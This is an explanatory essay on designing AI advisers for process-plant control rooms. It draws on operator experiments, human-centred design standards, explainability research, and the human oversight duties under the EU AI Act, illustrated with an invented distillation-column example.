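*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, even though the adviser was also on the screen. Several did not notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped some of the suggested steps. Some turned to the adviser only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure.

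People who tried to follow both the full procedures and the adviser sometimes thought that the two contradicted each other. They became confused, lost trust in the adviser and stopped using it. The procedures included troubleshooting and monitoring, while the adviser listed only the actions needed at that moment. Both can be correct and still seem to conflict to someone with little time to compare them.

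The averages for the adviser group thus include people who largely ignored the adviser. They are a fair measure of what happens when a company installs such software, but they probably understate the effect on people who follow the advice, whether good or bad.

Within the group, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who set controls closer to the agent's values tended to recover the plant faster and score higher on SPAM. The higher awareness scores seem to count against over-reliance, but two of the three SPAM questions for this group were about the adviser or its suggestions, and people who paid attention to it would naturally answer those better. The researchers also counted any departure from the agent's value as an error, so they could not have detected a participant who found a better value.

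Their close comparison of three pairs of participants suggests that no simple rule can say how closely to follow the agent. In two pairs, the person who followed both the advice and the agent's exact values did better than the one who relied on the procedures or used them as well. In the third pair, the person who followed the exact values more closely had more serious consequences than the one who concentrated on the general advice.

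Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using an adviser when operators have too little time for the normal procedures, and encouraging them to use the procedures otherwise. This would keep operators practised at diagnosing faults. But the study found no significant benefit in the scenario with the most alarms and competing tasks. Operators who rarely used the adviser would also have to learn its behaviour in the middle of an emergency.

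In that scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone. Amazu and colleagues observed that none did, because the other alarms kept distracting them. Some did not call the supervisor at all. A correct recommendation from an AI adviser can fail for the same reason as the supervisor's instruction if operators still have to respond to everything else on the console.

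Ordinary screen design also caused problems. One participant meant to close a diagram of the tank section but pressed the emergency shutdown button, because it and the close button were both blue. The researchers had already changed the shutdown button's colour after an earlier mix-up.

### Alarms, procedures and AI compared

The experiment had two further groups, which makes it possible to compare the adviser with simpler improvements. In all, 92 people took part. Amazu and colleagues asked them to rate how well the alarm priorities and procedures had supported them, and analysed 21 people in each group:

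| Support | Alarm priorities, scenario 1 | Alarm priorities, scenario 3 | Procedures, scenario 2 | Procedures, scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms without priorities | 2.81 | 2.19 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper procedures, alarms coloured by priority | 4.38 | 4.14 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms | 4.27 | 3.68 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms, AI adviser | 4.43 | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

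The scale is given as 1 to 5 in the methods section and 1 to 7 in the results section, though the scores look more like a five-point scale. Colouring alarms by priority, which needs no AI, made by far the clearest difference. In their lessons from the experiment, the researchers noted that people without the colours also took longer to react and opened more diagrams than they needed.

In the second scenario, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated their procedures significantly higher than the adviser group did. This doesn't prove that paper is better, because the adviser group had a reason to use the procedures less, and some of them never opened the on-screen version. Ratings of support also don't measure whether people chose the right action.

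The researchers infer from the similar ratings of the last two groups that an AI adviser can be added to existing procedures without disrupting them, but this contradicts the confusion they observed between the two sources. With 21 people in a group, a few can easily have a serious problem without making the difference in average ratings significant.

### Predicting who will fail

To test whether software could recognise an operator in difficulty, Abbas and colleagues also trained a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. The model used process readings, alarms and the participant's actions, and one of its three hidden states corresponded to a coming failure. They report 95.8 percent accuracy in the third scenario.

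That figure would correspond to 46 correct predictions out of 48. But the paper does not describe a test on people whose data was not used to train the model, or report how many failures the model missed and how many successful participants it wrongly flagged. The model also used the plant's readings as input, and failure becomes easier to predict as a reactor approaches its temperature limit, when there is less time to prevent it.

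The researchers propose that the AI could respond to such a prediction by offering to take over if the operator confirms. But an operator who is already overwhelmed would then have another decision to make, and would probably struggle to judge the offer. The researchers also suggest informing the supervisor, but acknowledge that sharing information about an operator's state raises ethical questions.

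In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues concentrated on records that a control room can collect without eye trackers or sensors on the operator's body. These include reaction and response times, how many procedures and plant diagrams the operator opened, and how many alarms they silenced and acknowledged. Control systems usually record manual actions already, but companies rarely analyse these records. At one gas company the team had studied, the way the system stored its data made it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour.

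They first used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct response as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a measure of behaviour and each b is a weight that the method estimates from past cases. As an invented example, suppose b₀ is 2 and each plant diagram opened contributes −0.5. Someone who opens two diagrams then has a 73 percent chance of responding correctly, and someone who opens eight has a 12 percent chance. The researchers kept the measures that improved the prediction most and put them in a Bayesian network, which can also represent how the measures depend on one another and give an estimate when some data are missing. They report that some of the measures helped to predict the outcome.

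Predictive measures are not necessarily things an operator should change. Response time is known only once the operator has responded, so a live warning would have to use the time elapsed so far. The number of diagrams opened is ambiguous. Amazu and colleagues treat opening many diagrams when only one is necessary as a sign of poor awareness, but in the study by Abbas and colleagues, the people who thought it most important to verify the adviser's suggestions also opened more diagrams. A company that used this count to identify struggling operators could discourage the ones who check the AI.

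## Human-centred design of AI advice and control room screens

Several problems in the formaldehyde experiment, such as the confusion between the blue shutdown and close buttons, had little to do with the quality of the AI. Designers can find such problems by watching people use the system before it is installed. Human-centred design is a way of organising that work.

### What the term covers

ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), covers four activities: studying the context in which people will use a system, specifying what they need, producing a design, and evaluating it against those needs. If the evaluation finds problems, designers return to the activity that caused them. ISO lists process control systems among the products the standard applies to.

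Usability polish is a much smaller job than human-centred design, and usually means tidying the labels and colours of a finished product. A different colour would have prevented the shutdown mistake, but it would not have settled whether operators should receive the adviser's short list and the full procedure at the same time. Human-centred design also has wider aims. BSI's *Ergonomics of human system interaction* (2019), the British edition of the standard, includes countering harm to health, safety and performance as well as satisfying users. A screen therefore falls short if operators like it but miss a wrong diagnosis when using it.

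Human-centred design also involves more than asking users what they want. Operators know their work better than any designer, but people are poor at predicting how they will behave with a tool they have never used. They also may not perform best with the design they prefer, as the eye-tracking study of nuisance alarms suggested. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, adds that few plants have mature AI systems, so few operators have experience to draw on when asked about their needs.

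### Observing the work

An invented example shows what the activities involve. A distillation column separates two solvents. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. If the condenser removes less heat than the steam supplies, vapour accumulates and the pressure rises. An alarm sounds at 1.8 bar, and the safety instrumented system cuts off the steam at 2.3 bar. When the cooling fails, the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute, so the operator has 10 minutes between the alarm and the steam cut-off. The company wants an AI adviser that recommends a steam flow and diagnoses the cause when the pressure rises.

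ISO 11064 is the counterpart of ISO 9241-210 for control rooms. Its first part, BSI's *Ergonomic design of control centres* (2001), sets out five phases: clarification, analysis and definition, conceptual design, detailed design, and operational feedback. It applies to technological upgrades as well as new control centres, so having an existing control room is no reason for a company to skip it.

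The designers start by interviewing board operators and sitting with them on day and night shifts, during steady running and, if possible, a start-up. EXPLAIN's interviewers asked about the risks of the process, whether the existing systems were always correct and which parts of them were hard to understand. At the column, the operators ask in interviews for a longer pressure trend. They don't mention that whenever the pressure rises, they open another screen to compare the cooling water temperatures, then radio a field operator to check the water pump. The designers learn this by watching them. An adviser designed without accounting for this habit would give operators a diagnosis without the readings they use to judge it.

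### Analysing the critical task

Safety-critical task analysis takes a task that could cause or worsen a serious accident and breaks it into steps. For each step, the analysts work out what the operator needs to know and what could go wrong. Johnsen and Park recommend using the results to design screens, procedures, training and the division of responsibilities. For a pressure rise in the column, the analysis might look like this:

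| Step | What the operator needs to know | Likely error | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the rise | The pressure and its trend | Misses it among other alarms | The warning always appears in the same place |
| Find the cause | Cooling water flow and temperatures, and a second pressure reading | Accepts the first plausible cause | These readings appear beside the diagnosis |
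| Choose a response | Time left before the trip, and the effect on neighbouring units | Opens a vent when he should reduce the steam | The screen shows the time left |
| Act | The present steam flow | Changes the wrong valve | The screen links directly to the steam controller |
| Check the result | When the pressure should start to fall | Assumes that the action worked | The screen marks the expected time |

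Adding times makes the analysis more useful. Suppose it takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 1 to compare the water temperatures, 5 to get a report from the field operator, 1 to reduce the steam and 2 for the pressure to respond. The total is 10 minutes, which is all the time available. Reducing the steam before the field report arrives cuts this to 5 minutes. It loses some production but is easy to reverse, so the designers decide that the adviser should recommend doing it first and looking for the exact cause afterwards. Improving the algorithm would not have led them to this decision, which came from timing the steps.

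Analysts need to study the task as people actually do it, which may differ from the procedure. Johnsen and Park describe a ship's bridge design project that combined interviews and observation with eye tracking, simulators and prototypes. Users were highly satisfied with the bridge, and it won safety and design awards. These results are encouraging, but they cannot show that the bridge prevented accidents.

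### Deciding what the AI may do

The classic aid for dividing tasks between people and machines is a list from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It gives perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement as human strengths, and speed, repetitive work and calculation as machine strengths. Designers could then give each task to whichever is better at it. ISO (1999), the predecessor of the current standard, included "an appropriate allocation of function between users and technology" among its principles.

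Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised this approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that giving one task to a machine also changes the rest of the person's work. At the column, an operator with an adviser has to judge a diagnosis instead of finding the cause himself. This needs much of the same knowledge but gives him less practice in using it. The list is also out of date, because recognising patterns is now one of the main uses of machine learning.

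Johnsen and Park still include an adapted Fitts list in the definition of a project. The list has some use as an early checklist because it makes designers write down who does what. But for each task designers give to the machine, they should also ask what the operator would have to do if the machine were wrong or unavailable, and whether the operator could do it in time.

For the column, the designers let the AI calculate and forecast continuously, name likely causes and recommend a steam flow. The operator makes the change, and the AI cannot open the vent or alter the trip. In the last three minutes before the trip, the AI stops offering new diagnoses, and the screen shows a recommendation from a fixed rule to reduce the steam. The designers chose the fixed rule because nobody can evaluate a new diagnosis in that time.

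### Putting the physics on the screen

IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), covers the design, use and maintenance of process control screens. It draws on ISA-101, an older American standard. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, describes the four levels of display in ISA-101: an overview, a display for each unit, detailed displays for carrying out tasks, and diagnostic displays. The column's pressure belongs on the overview, the condenser and steam on the unit display, the steam controller on a detailed display, and the condition of the instruments on a diagnostic display. These screens are commonly grey so that colour stands out when something is abnormal.

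These conventions help operators find a number but not necessarily understand it. In ecological interface design, the screen shows the physical limits and relationships of the process, so operators can see a problem instead of calculating it. Designers begin with a work domain analysis, which maps the plant's purposes and the functions and equipment that serve them. EXPLAIN points out that this method starts from what the system has to do, so it depends less on how well users can describe their tasks.

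At the column, the central relationship is the balance between the heat that the steam supplies and the heat that the condenser removes. The heat removed is

Q = m × c × (T_out − T_in)

where m is the flow of cooling water, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.18 kJ), and the T's are the water temperatures. With 20 kg of water a second warming by 10°C, Q is about 840 kW. Suppose that the steam supplies the same amount and that the heat carried by the feed and products cancels out. The screen shows two bars of equal height.

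If the pump weakens, the flow might fall to 12 kg a second and the water might warm by 14°C. The condenser then removes only about 700 kW, and the operator sees a gap between the bars. If only the pressure gauge has drifted, its reading rises but the bars stay level. The display helps the operator tell a cooling failure from a faulty gauge without relying on the AI. A similar display of the flows in and out of the tower at Texas City would have exposed the contradiction that the crew missed.

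Ecological displays depend on instruments too. If the water flow meter sticks at 20 kg a second while the true flow falls to 12, the calculation gives 1,170 kW. The condenser seems to remove far more heat than the steam supplies while the pressure rises, which makes no physical sense. An operator who has practised with the display would suspect the meter, but one who hasn't might conclude that the cooling is working unusually well.

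### Explaining the model and explaining the process

Designers can explain a diagnosis in terms of the model or the process. An explanation of the model describes how the software reached its output, for example that the temperature of the outgoing water contributed most to the diagnosis. An explanation of the process describes what is happening in the plant, for example that the condenser is removing 140 kW less heat than the steam supplies. An operator can check the statement about the heat against the instruments. The statement about the model is much less useful to the operator because it may accurately describe how the software reached a wrong diagnosis.

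The EXPLAIN project tried both kinds with industrial users between 2022 and 2025. Its 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands worked on eight applications, including mining, pulp and paper, and power generation. The researchers carried out three rounds of design and evaluation. They turned each need for explanation into a question a user might ask, such as "Has it happened before?", and then looked for a technique to answer it.

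The Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB developed two of the dashboards. The one for the mining company Boliden forecasts a flotation process, in which air bubbles carry mineral particles out of a mixture of ore and water. The other, for the German power producer LEAG, detects abnormal behaviour in a power plant. Users reacted differently to each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Where | Users' reaction |
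|---|---|---|
| A band showing the uncertainty of the forecast | Flotation | Some grasped the idea better than others |
| Similar past situations | Flotation | Useful as a source of successful strategies, but confusing when laid over current trends |
| Current sensor trends | Flotation | More useful to operators than a list of the available models |
| Similar past situations | Power plant | Very helpful, especially with logbook entries that suggested solutions |
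| The measurements that contributed most to the detection | Power plant | The most helpful feature |
| How the signal should have looked | Power plant | Mostly very helpful, since operators otherwise made the comparison by hand |

Users in the power plant liked an explanation of the model best because it could direct a field operator to the fault, so in practice they treated it as a statement about the process. This works when the measurement that influenced the model is close to the fault. But EXPLAIN warns that such methods often rest on correlations, while operators think in terms of cause and effect. A measurement can be influential because it responds quickly to a fault somewhere else, and the field operator would then go to the wrong equipment.

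The power plant operators wanted the AI only to alert them, not to act, and preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than keep it always in view. Opening it on demand keeps the screens clear, but several participants in the formaldehyde experiment did not notice advice that was already displayed. For the column, the designers therefore put a short warning in a fixed place and the full explanation one click away.

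EXPLAIN also found that operators often don't distinguish the model from the software that explains it. A bad explanation can make them reject a correct diagnosis, and a clear one can make them accept a wrong diagnosis, so designers need to evaluate the model and the explanation software separately. In one questionnaire in the guidebook, users rate nine statements, including that the explanation was easy to understand and that it was complete. An operator could agree with all nine even if a clear explanation had convinced them of a wrong diagnosis. The project's results are mainly users' opinions, and it reports no controlled test in which the AI was wrong.

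### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Experiments outside the process industries have tested this directly, with mixed results. One of the more favourable is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, by Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016). Thirty participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles with software that recommended plans, some of them wrong. The participants made better decisions about whether to accept a plan as the software disclosed more of its reasoning and expected outcomes, and their workload did not increase.

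*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found less benefit when people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

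*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. In five experiments, most of them using mazes, the researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the effort needed to check the AI's answer with the explanation. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the task unaided, but people tended to accept the answer when checking remained about as hard.

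This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, p × d × L > c. The heat bars reduce c, the burden of checking, from a five-minute wait to a glance, and they may raise d, the chance that the check reveals an error. A list of influential measurements may do neither, and it can take up attention that the operator needs for looking at the plant.

Most of these participants worked online on unfamiliar tasks with little at stake, so the results can guide the design of the column's adviser but can't predict how its operators will behave. Research on control rooms has not provided the missing evidence. Of the 25 studies that Mancuso and colleagues analysed, only seven dealt with explainability, and those that evaluated it with users often asked how clear the explanations seemed.

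### What-if displays, stated uncertainty and diagnosis first

A what-if display forecasts the results of different actions. At the column, it could show the pressure over the next ten minutes if the operator reduced the steam, opened the vent or did nothing. One operator Öberg interviewed did not want forecasts of trends, which he or she could already make, but was open to simulating a change before making it. But the forecasts usually depend on the same diagnosis as the advice. If the AI wrongly concludes that air has collected in the condenser, it will also wrongly forecast that opening the vent will lower the pressure. The display is still useful after the operator acts, because if the pressure keeps rising when it was forecast to fall, that is evidence against the diagnosis.

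An AI might display a 70 percent chance of a cooling failure, 25 percent of trapped air and 5 percent of a faulty gauge, so that the operator keeps an alternative in mind. These figures are meaningful only if about 70 percent of the diagnoses rated at 70 percent prove correct, which is hard to check for rare faults. Even if the 70 percent figure is accurate, the success rate over 40 such diagnoses could easily fall anywhere between about 56 and 84 percent by chance. The percentages also cover only the causes that the designers included, and they add up to 100 even if the real cause is something else.

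The third option is to ask for the operator's own diagnosis before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. The 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing ingredients. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Choosing designs by satisfaction scores alone could therefore rule out the most effective ones.

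Asking column operators for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's advice would also keep them in practice at diagnosis, a skill Bainbridge feared they would lose. Choosing a cause from a short list might take 30 seconds, which is acceptable in a 10-minute window, but during an alarm flood the question would add to the operator's workload. An operator who has committed to a wrong diagnosis may also defend it against correct advice. Even when the operator and the AI agree, both may have relied on the same faulty gauge.

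For the column, asking first is the best choice when there is time, with the heat bars already on the screen. The designers add the what-if display for planned changes and show uncertainty in words and figures when two causes are nearly equally likely. They skip the question when less than five minutes remain before the trip. This combination is a reasonable guess based on experiments on other tasks, and the operators still have to test it.

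### Testing with upsets and wrong advice

EXPLAIN recommends cheap, simple prototypes while many designs are still possible, then more realistic ones for measuring how well people understand and use the advice. Paper sketches are enough to discover that two operators interpret a symbol differently. To find out whether operators catch a wrong diagnosis, the designers need a working screen connected to a simulator, and scenarios in which the right response varies:

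| What happens at the column | What the adviser shows | The right response |
|---|---|---|
| The water pump weakens | A cooling failure | Reduce the steam |
| The water pump weakens | Trapped air, with advice to open the vent | Reject the advice and reduce the steam |
| The pressure gauge drifts upwards | A cooling failure | Notice the balanced heat and check the second gauge |
| The water pump weakens | Nothing | Respond to the pressure alarm without the adviser |
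| The water pump weakens during an alarm flood | A cooling failure, then a blank screen | Finish the response by hand |

Designers should measure how often operators accept advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Reliance is calibrated when it matches how good the advice is in each situation. Suppose that operators who see a list of influential measurements accept 95 percent of correct recommendations and 70 percent of wrong ones. With the heat bars, and when they make their own diagnosis first, they accept 90 percent of correct recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones. The second design clearly helps them tell correct advice from wrong advice, but it also makes them reject more correct advice.

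Whether that is worth it depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Among 1,000 recommendations with 5 errors, the list of measurements leads on average to 3.5 wrong actions and about 50 needless rejections. The heat bars lead to 1.5 wrong actions and about 100 needless rejections. Avoiding two wrong actions therefore adds about 50 needless rejections, which is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 25 times as much harm as a needless rejection. This is almost certainly true of opening a vent on a column full of solvent vapour. It may not be true of a small adjustment to save steam, and the designers could leave out the extra step there.

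Small tests can't prove that a design is safe. Even if operators accepted wrong diagnoses 22 percent of the time, there would be about a 5 percent chance that 12 operators who each faced one would all reject it. Experienced operators are also hard to recruit, as EXPLAIN found, because they are few and busy. A company can learn more from each session by including several kinds of failure, but operators who have just caught one false diagnosis will be more wary of the next.

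A project can track this work with human readiness levels. The American scale that Johnsen and Park recommend has nine levels, from basic research on the people who will use a system to its successful use in operation. It complements the better-known technology readiness levels. An AI adviser that accurately diagnoses a year of recorded data may be technically advanced, but its human readiness is still low if no operator has used it in a simulated upset. Showing both levels in the same progress report makes the difference harder for managers to overlook.

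### Screens that change with the situation

An adaptive screen changes what it shows depending on the state of the plant, the task or the user, instead of adding advice to a fixed screen. It might enlarge the condenser readings when the pressure rises, so that the operator has less to search through. But operators learn where everything is, so they may lose time when something moves.

Öberg, who wrote her thesis in cooperation with ABB, examined how generative AI could drive such screens. Her abstract refers to interviews with eight operators, but her participant list has only one operator and one operator leader, both from pulp and paper. The others were designers, managers and specialists. The interviews are still informative about the main worry, which is changes to a familiar screen. The operator said such changes would slow the search for errors, and the operator leader compared them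 to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. Both were more positive about help with solving problems. The operator liked the idea of a fixed alarm screen whose content changed to show possible actions, relevant trends and earlier solutions.

Her six design principles follow this preference. The screen should adapt only within fixed areas, and colour should mark only deviations. Alarm lists should keep their place while the software adds context, and the system should combine information from different sources and earlier shifts. It should adapt less when time is short or the software is uncertain. Operators should be able to see why something has changed and to override it.

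Two of these principles conflict. The software is supposed to reduce searching when the workload is high but adapt less when time is short, and in an upset both conditions usually hold. A designer could resolve this by letting the software change only the content of one familiar panel. Deciding when time is short is also a practical problem. If the screen switches to a simpler mode at that moment, the operator faces a changed screen at the start of an emergency.

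Average search times can hide this drawback. Suppose an adaptive screen saves 5 seconds on each of 100 searches in a shift but adds 40 seconds to one search during an upset. The operator saves more than seven minutes overall, but the 40-second delay could matter far more if the upset develops as fast as the surge in the Toledo naphtha drum.

In Öberg's one-hour workshop, six designers saw three of the principles and had ten minutes to read them and sketch a display. Four chose to work with the principle on alarms. The designers found the principles clear, but Öberg did not build a working screen, and the workshop does not show that an adaptive screen reduces operators' workload or preserves their awareness. She also cites research in which temporary menus increased mental load compared with fixed ones. Until someone tests adaptive screens with operators during process upsets, a company would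 be wise to keep the layout fixed and adapt only the content of a dedicated panel.

### Revising the design after installation

Operational feedback, the last phase of ISO 11064, takes place while the system is in use. On hot afternoons, the column's cooling water gets warmer, the pressure rises slightly and the adviser warns of a cooling failure. Operators dismiss the warning because the pressure always recovers by evening. If engineers retrain the model on these dismissals, it may learn not to warn on hot days, when the condenser has the least spare capacity and a failing pump would be most dangerous.

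The EXPLAIN project had related problems with feedback. Operators with different experience may label similar situations differently, and retraining a complex model can take hours or days. The project suggests giving more weight to experienced users and having experts review the feedback. For the column, the designers would do better to change the calculation to account for the temperature of the incoming water, and record why operators dismiss a warning as well as how often.

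Every revision can introduce new errors, so the company has to repeat the tests that use wrong advice. IEC lists management of change among the exclusions of IEC 63303, so the standard doesn't help the company decide when a change is big enough to require this. The plant's own change procedure therefore has to cover new versions of the model.

### Missing techniques and late involvement

The standards are often criticised for naming activities without explaining how to carry them out. ISO acknowledges that its standard does not cover methods and techniques in detail. Johnsen and Park cite the same criticism of ISO 11064 and fill the gap with task analysis, alarm standards, workload assessment and user tests. A standard that covers both vending machines and refineries could hardly prescribe one method for all of them. But this lets a company claim to have completed every activity with one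 interview, one sketch and a satisfaction questionnaire. Buyers and regulators can guard against this by asking for results, such as how many operators rejected a false diagnosis in the simulator.

Projects also tend to consider human factors late, which is harder to fix. Johnsen and Park mention a 2024 talk in which the Norwegian oil company Equinor criticised the lack of a human-oriented approach in designing and upgrading drillers' cabins. Rules alone have not solved the problem. When Norway's regulator audited offshore alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks, even though ISO 11064 was mandatory.

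Even EXPLAIN, which urges developers to involve users early and often, advises them to consider explainability after achieving solid AI performance. This is partly sensible, because a good explanation of a bad model helps nobody, but by then the developers have chosen the model's inputs and outputs. If they trained the column's adviser only on pressures and steam flows, and the plant has no meter on the cooling water, screen designers cannot add the heat balance later without new instruments.

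A company that starts early may also find that it needs less AI than it planned. EXPLAIN recommends considering rule-based systems and other established methods before choosing machine learning. The column's heat bars need only a few measurements and some multiplication, so the tests should include a group of operators who have the bars but no adviser. If that group handles the upsets as well as operators with the adviser, the company can spend the money for the adviser on the cooling pump instead.

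## Human oversight and meaningful human control

A company that installs AI in a control room has to decide who may refuse the AI's advice, who may stop it and how much it may do without human approval. Lawmakers call these arrangements human oversight. Meaningful human control is a stronger requirement, under which people, technology and organisation must together allow humans to steer the system within human limits.

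### Approval, supervision and limits

At the distillation column, the operator could approve every change in steam flow before it happens, an arrangement engineers often call a human "in the loop". Alternatively, the AI could change the flow on its own while the operator watches and can intervene, with the human "on the loop". Or engineers could set limits in advance on what the AI may do, for example by letting it move the steam valve only between 40 and 70 percent open, and by no more than 2 percentage points a minute.

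None of these gives people control unless they have information, time, competence and authority:

| | Information | Time | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Evidence that does not come from the AI | Enough to check before deciding | Can judge the advice and think of an alternative | May refuse without getting into trouble |
| Supervising | What the AI is doing and whether it is unusual | Enough to notice a problem and take over | Can run the unit by hand | May stop the AI without asking |
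| Setting limits | Hazard studies and tests with failed instruments | Weeks, but all of them before the upset | Knows the process and the model | May refuse to put the system into service |

Limits on the AI's actions are valuable because nobody has to react during an upset, but engineers can set them only for the hazards they foresee. For example, a column with its steam valve 70 percent open may be safe while the condenser works normally but unsafe when the cooling pump weakens. A better limit would also stop the AI from adding steam whenever the condenser removes less heat than the steam supplies.

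### Forty recommendations an hour

An operator who has to approve 40 recommendations an hour, with no other work, has an average of 90 seconds for each. If checking a recommendation takes four minutes, the operator can verify at most 15 of the 40.

Suppose an operator receives 480 recommendations over a 12-hour shift and one in 200 is wrong, an average of 2.4 per shift. If he spends 40 minutes of every hour checking 10 of that hour's 40 recommendations, chosen at random, and catches 90 percent of the errors among them, he stops 22.5 percent of the wrong recommendations. On average, he still approves almost two wrong ones per shift. He may be competent, well informed and free to refuse, but he does not have time to check every recommendation.

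Sorting the recommendations by risk would help more than hiring a second operator to approve them. If 37 of the 40 are small steam adjustments, the AI could make those itself within fixed limits. The operator would then spend 12 minutes an hour checking the other three, which might open a vent or change the feed. He would approve far fewer actions but have more control over the dangerous ones. This works only if the limits are sound, because nobody would check the 37 adjustments individually.

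Interface design can also bias decisions. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason, a busy operator will tend to approve. A record of hundreds of approvals is therefore weak evidence of meaningful oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, suggests the more demanding test of whether an organisation could show, six months later, what the reviewer saw and which version of the model made the recommendation.

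### When only an absent supervisor can stop the AI

Now suppose the AI controls the steam directly, and only the shift supervisor may switch it off. He knows the column well but has spent the past two hours at another unit, so he does not know what has been happening. The board operator has followed the process but has no authority to switch the AI off.

The column's pressure alarm gives the operator 10 minutes before the safety system cuts off the steam. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm and 1 to compare the water temperatures. Reaching the supervisor takes 3 minutes, and explaining the situation takes another 4. Reducing the steam takes 1 minute, and the pressure responds after 2 more. The total is 12 minutes, which is 2 more than the operator has. Without the call, it would be 5. The supervisor could save time by agreeing at once, but the call would still delay the response,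 and he would not have exercised any judgement.

The Toledo coordinator, who approved the bypass too late, had also been unable to see the danger. A company can avoid such delays by letting the board operator stop the AI at any time and requiring the supervisor's consent only to restart it. The operator must know about this rule and be able to run the column without the AI, or stopping it will create a new problem.

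### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The current text of the requirement is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable screens and controls. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so it is no substitute for an accurate model. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks,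 autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or specifies what the deployer has to do.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean at the column |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The operator knows that the adviser has no start-up data and can see when one of its instruments fails |
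| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | He has met convincing false diagnoses in training |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | He knows that a recommendation does not always mean that the fault is probable |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can refuse advice to open the vent |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One switch returns the steam valve to the ordinary controller |

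Clause (b), on awareness of automation bias, is the weakest of these. A provider could try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but a warning alone was not enough for most of the Berlin students. Knowing about automation bias does not reliably protect people from it. A buyer who wants more can point to paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, since oversight known to be unreliable hardly meets that requirement.

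Clause (d) gives the overseer a choice "in any particular situation", so a site rule requiring operators to shed load at every forecast would conflict with it. The clause also refers to the overseer's ability to "reverse" an output, which some equipment doesn't fully allow. For example, an operator who closes a vent can't retrieve the vapour already released.

A stop button, as in clause (e), suits a robot better than a distillation column. When the AI stops, the steam valve might stay where it was, return to conventional control or be left for the operator to move. If the AI had opened the valve too far, leaving it there would be dangerous. The designers have to define a safe state for each way the AI can stop, including a crash during a process upset.

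Paragraph 5 requires two competent people to confirm a match made by certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to process plants. A second person's confirmation would make sense there for a slow, irreversible decision, but not for one that has to be made within minutes.

### What the company using the system must do

The deployer's central duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A company would have trouble showing that it had done this if only an absent supervisor could switch off the AI, because the person following the process would lack the necessary authority.

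Neither article mentions the time an overseer needs to judge the output, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The better reading is that the articles still do not permit 40 approvals an hour, even if the operator has training and may refuse, because nobody can oversee a system effectively at a pace that rules out checking. However, a clause-by-clause reading might seem to permit that pace, and an inspector would have to argue against it from the general words "effectively" and "support". A requirement to measure the available time would settle the question.

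Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions and monitor it. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, which at a plant would include keeping transmitters working properly. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The plant then has to run without the AI, perhaps for months, so the company can comply safely only if its operators have kept their skills.

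Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is short for a process plant, which may go longer than that without a start-up. The near miss that foreshadowed the Toledo fire happened almost three years before it. A company that wants to learn from rare events would have to keep its logs much longer.

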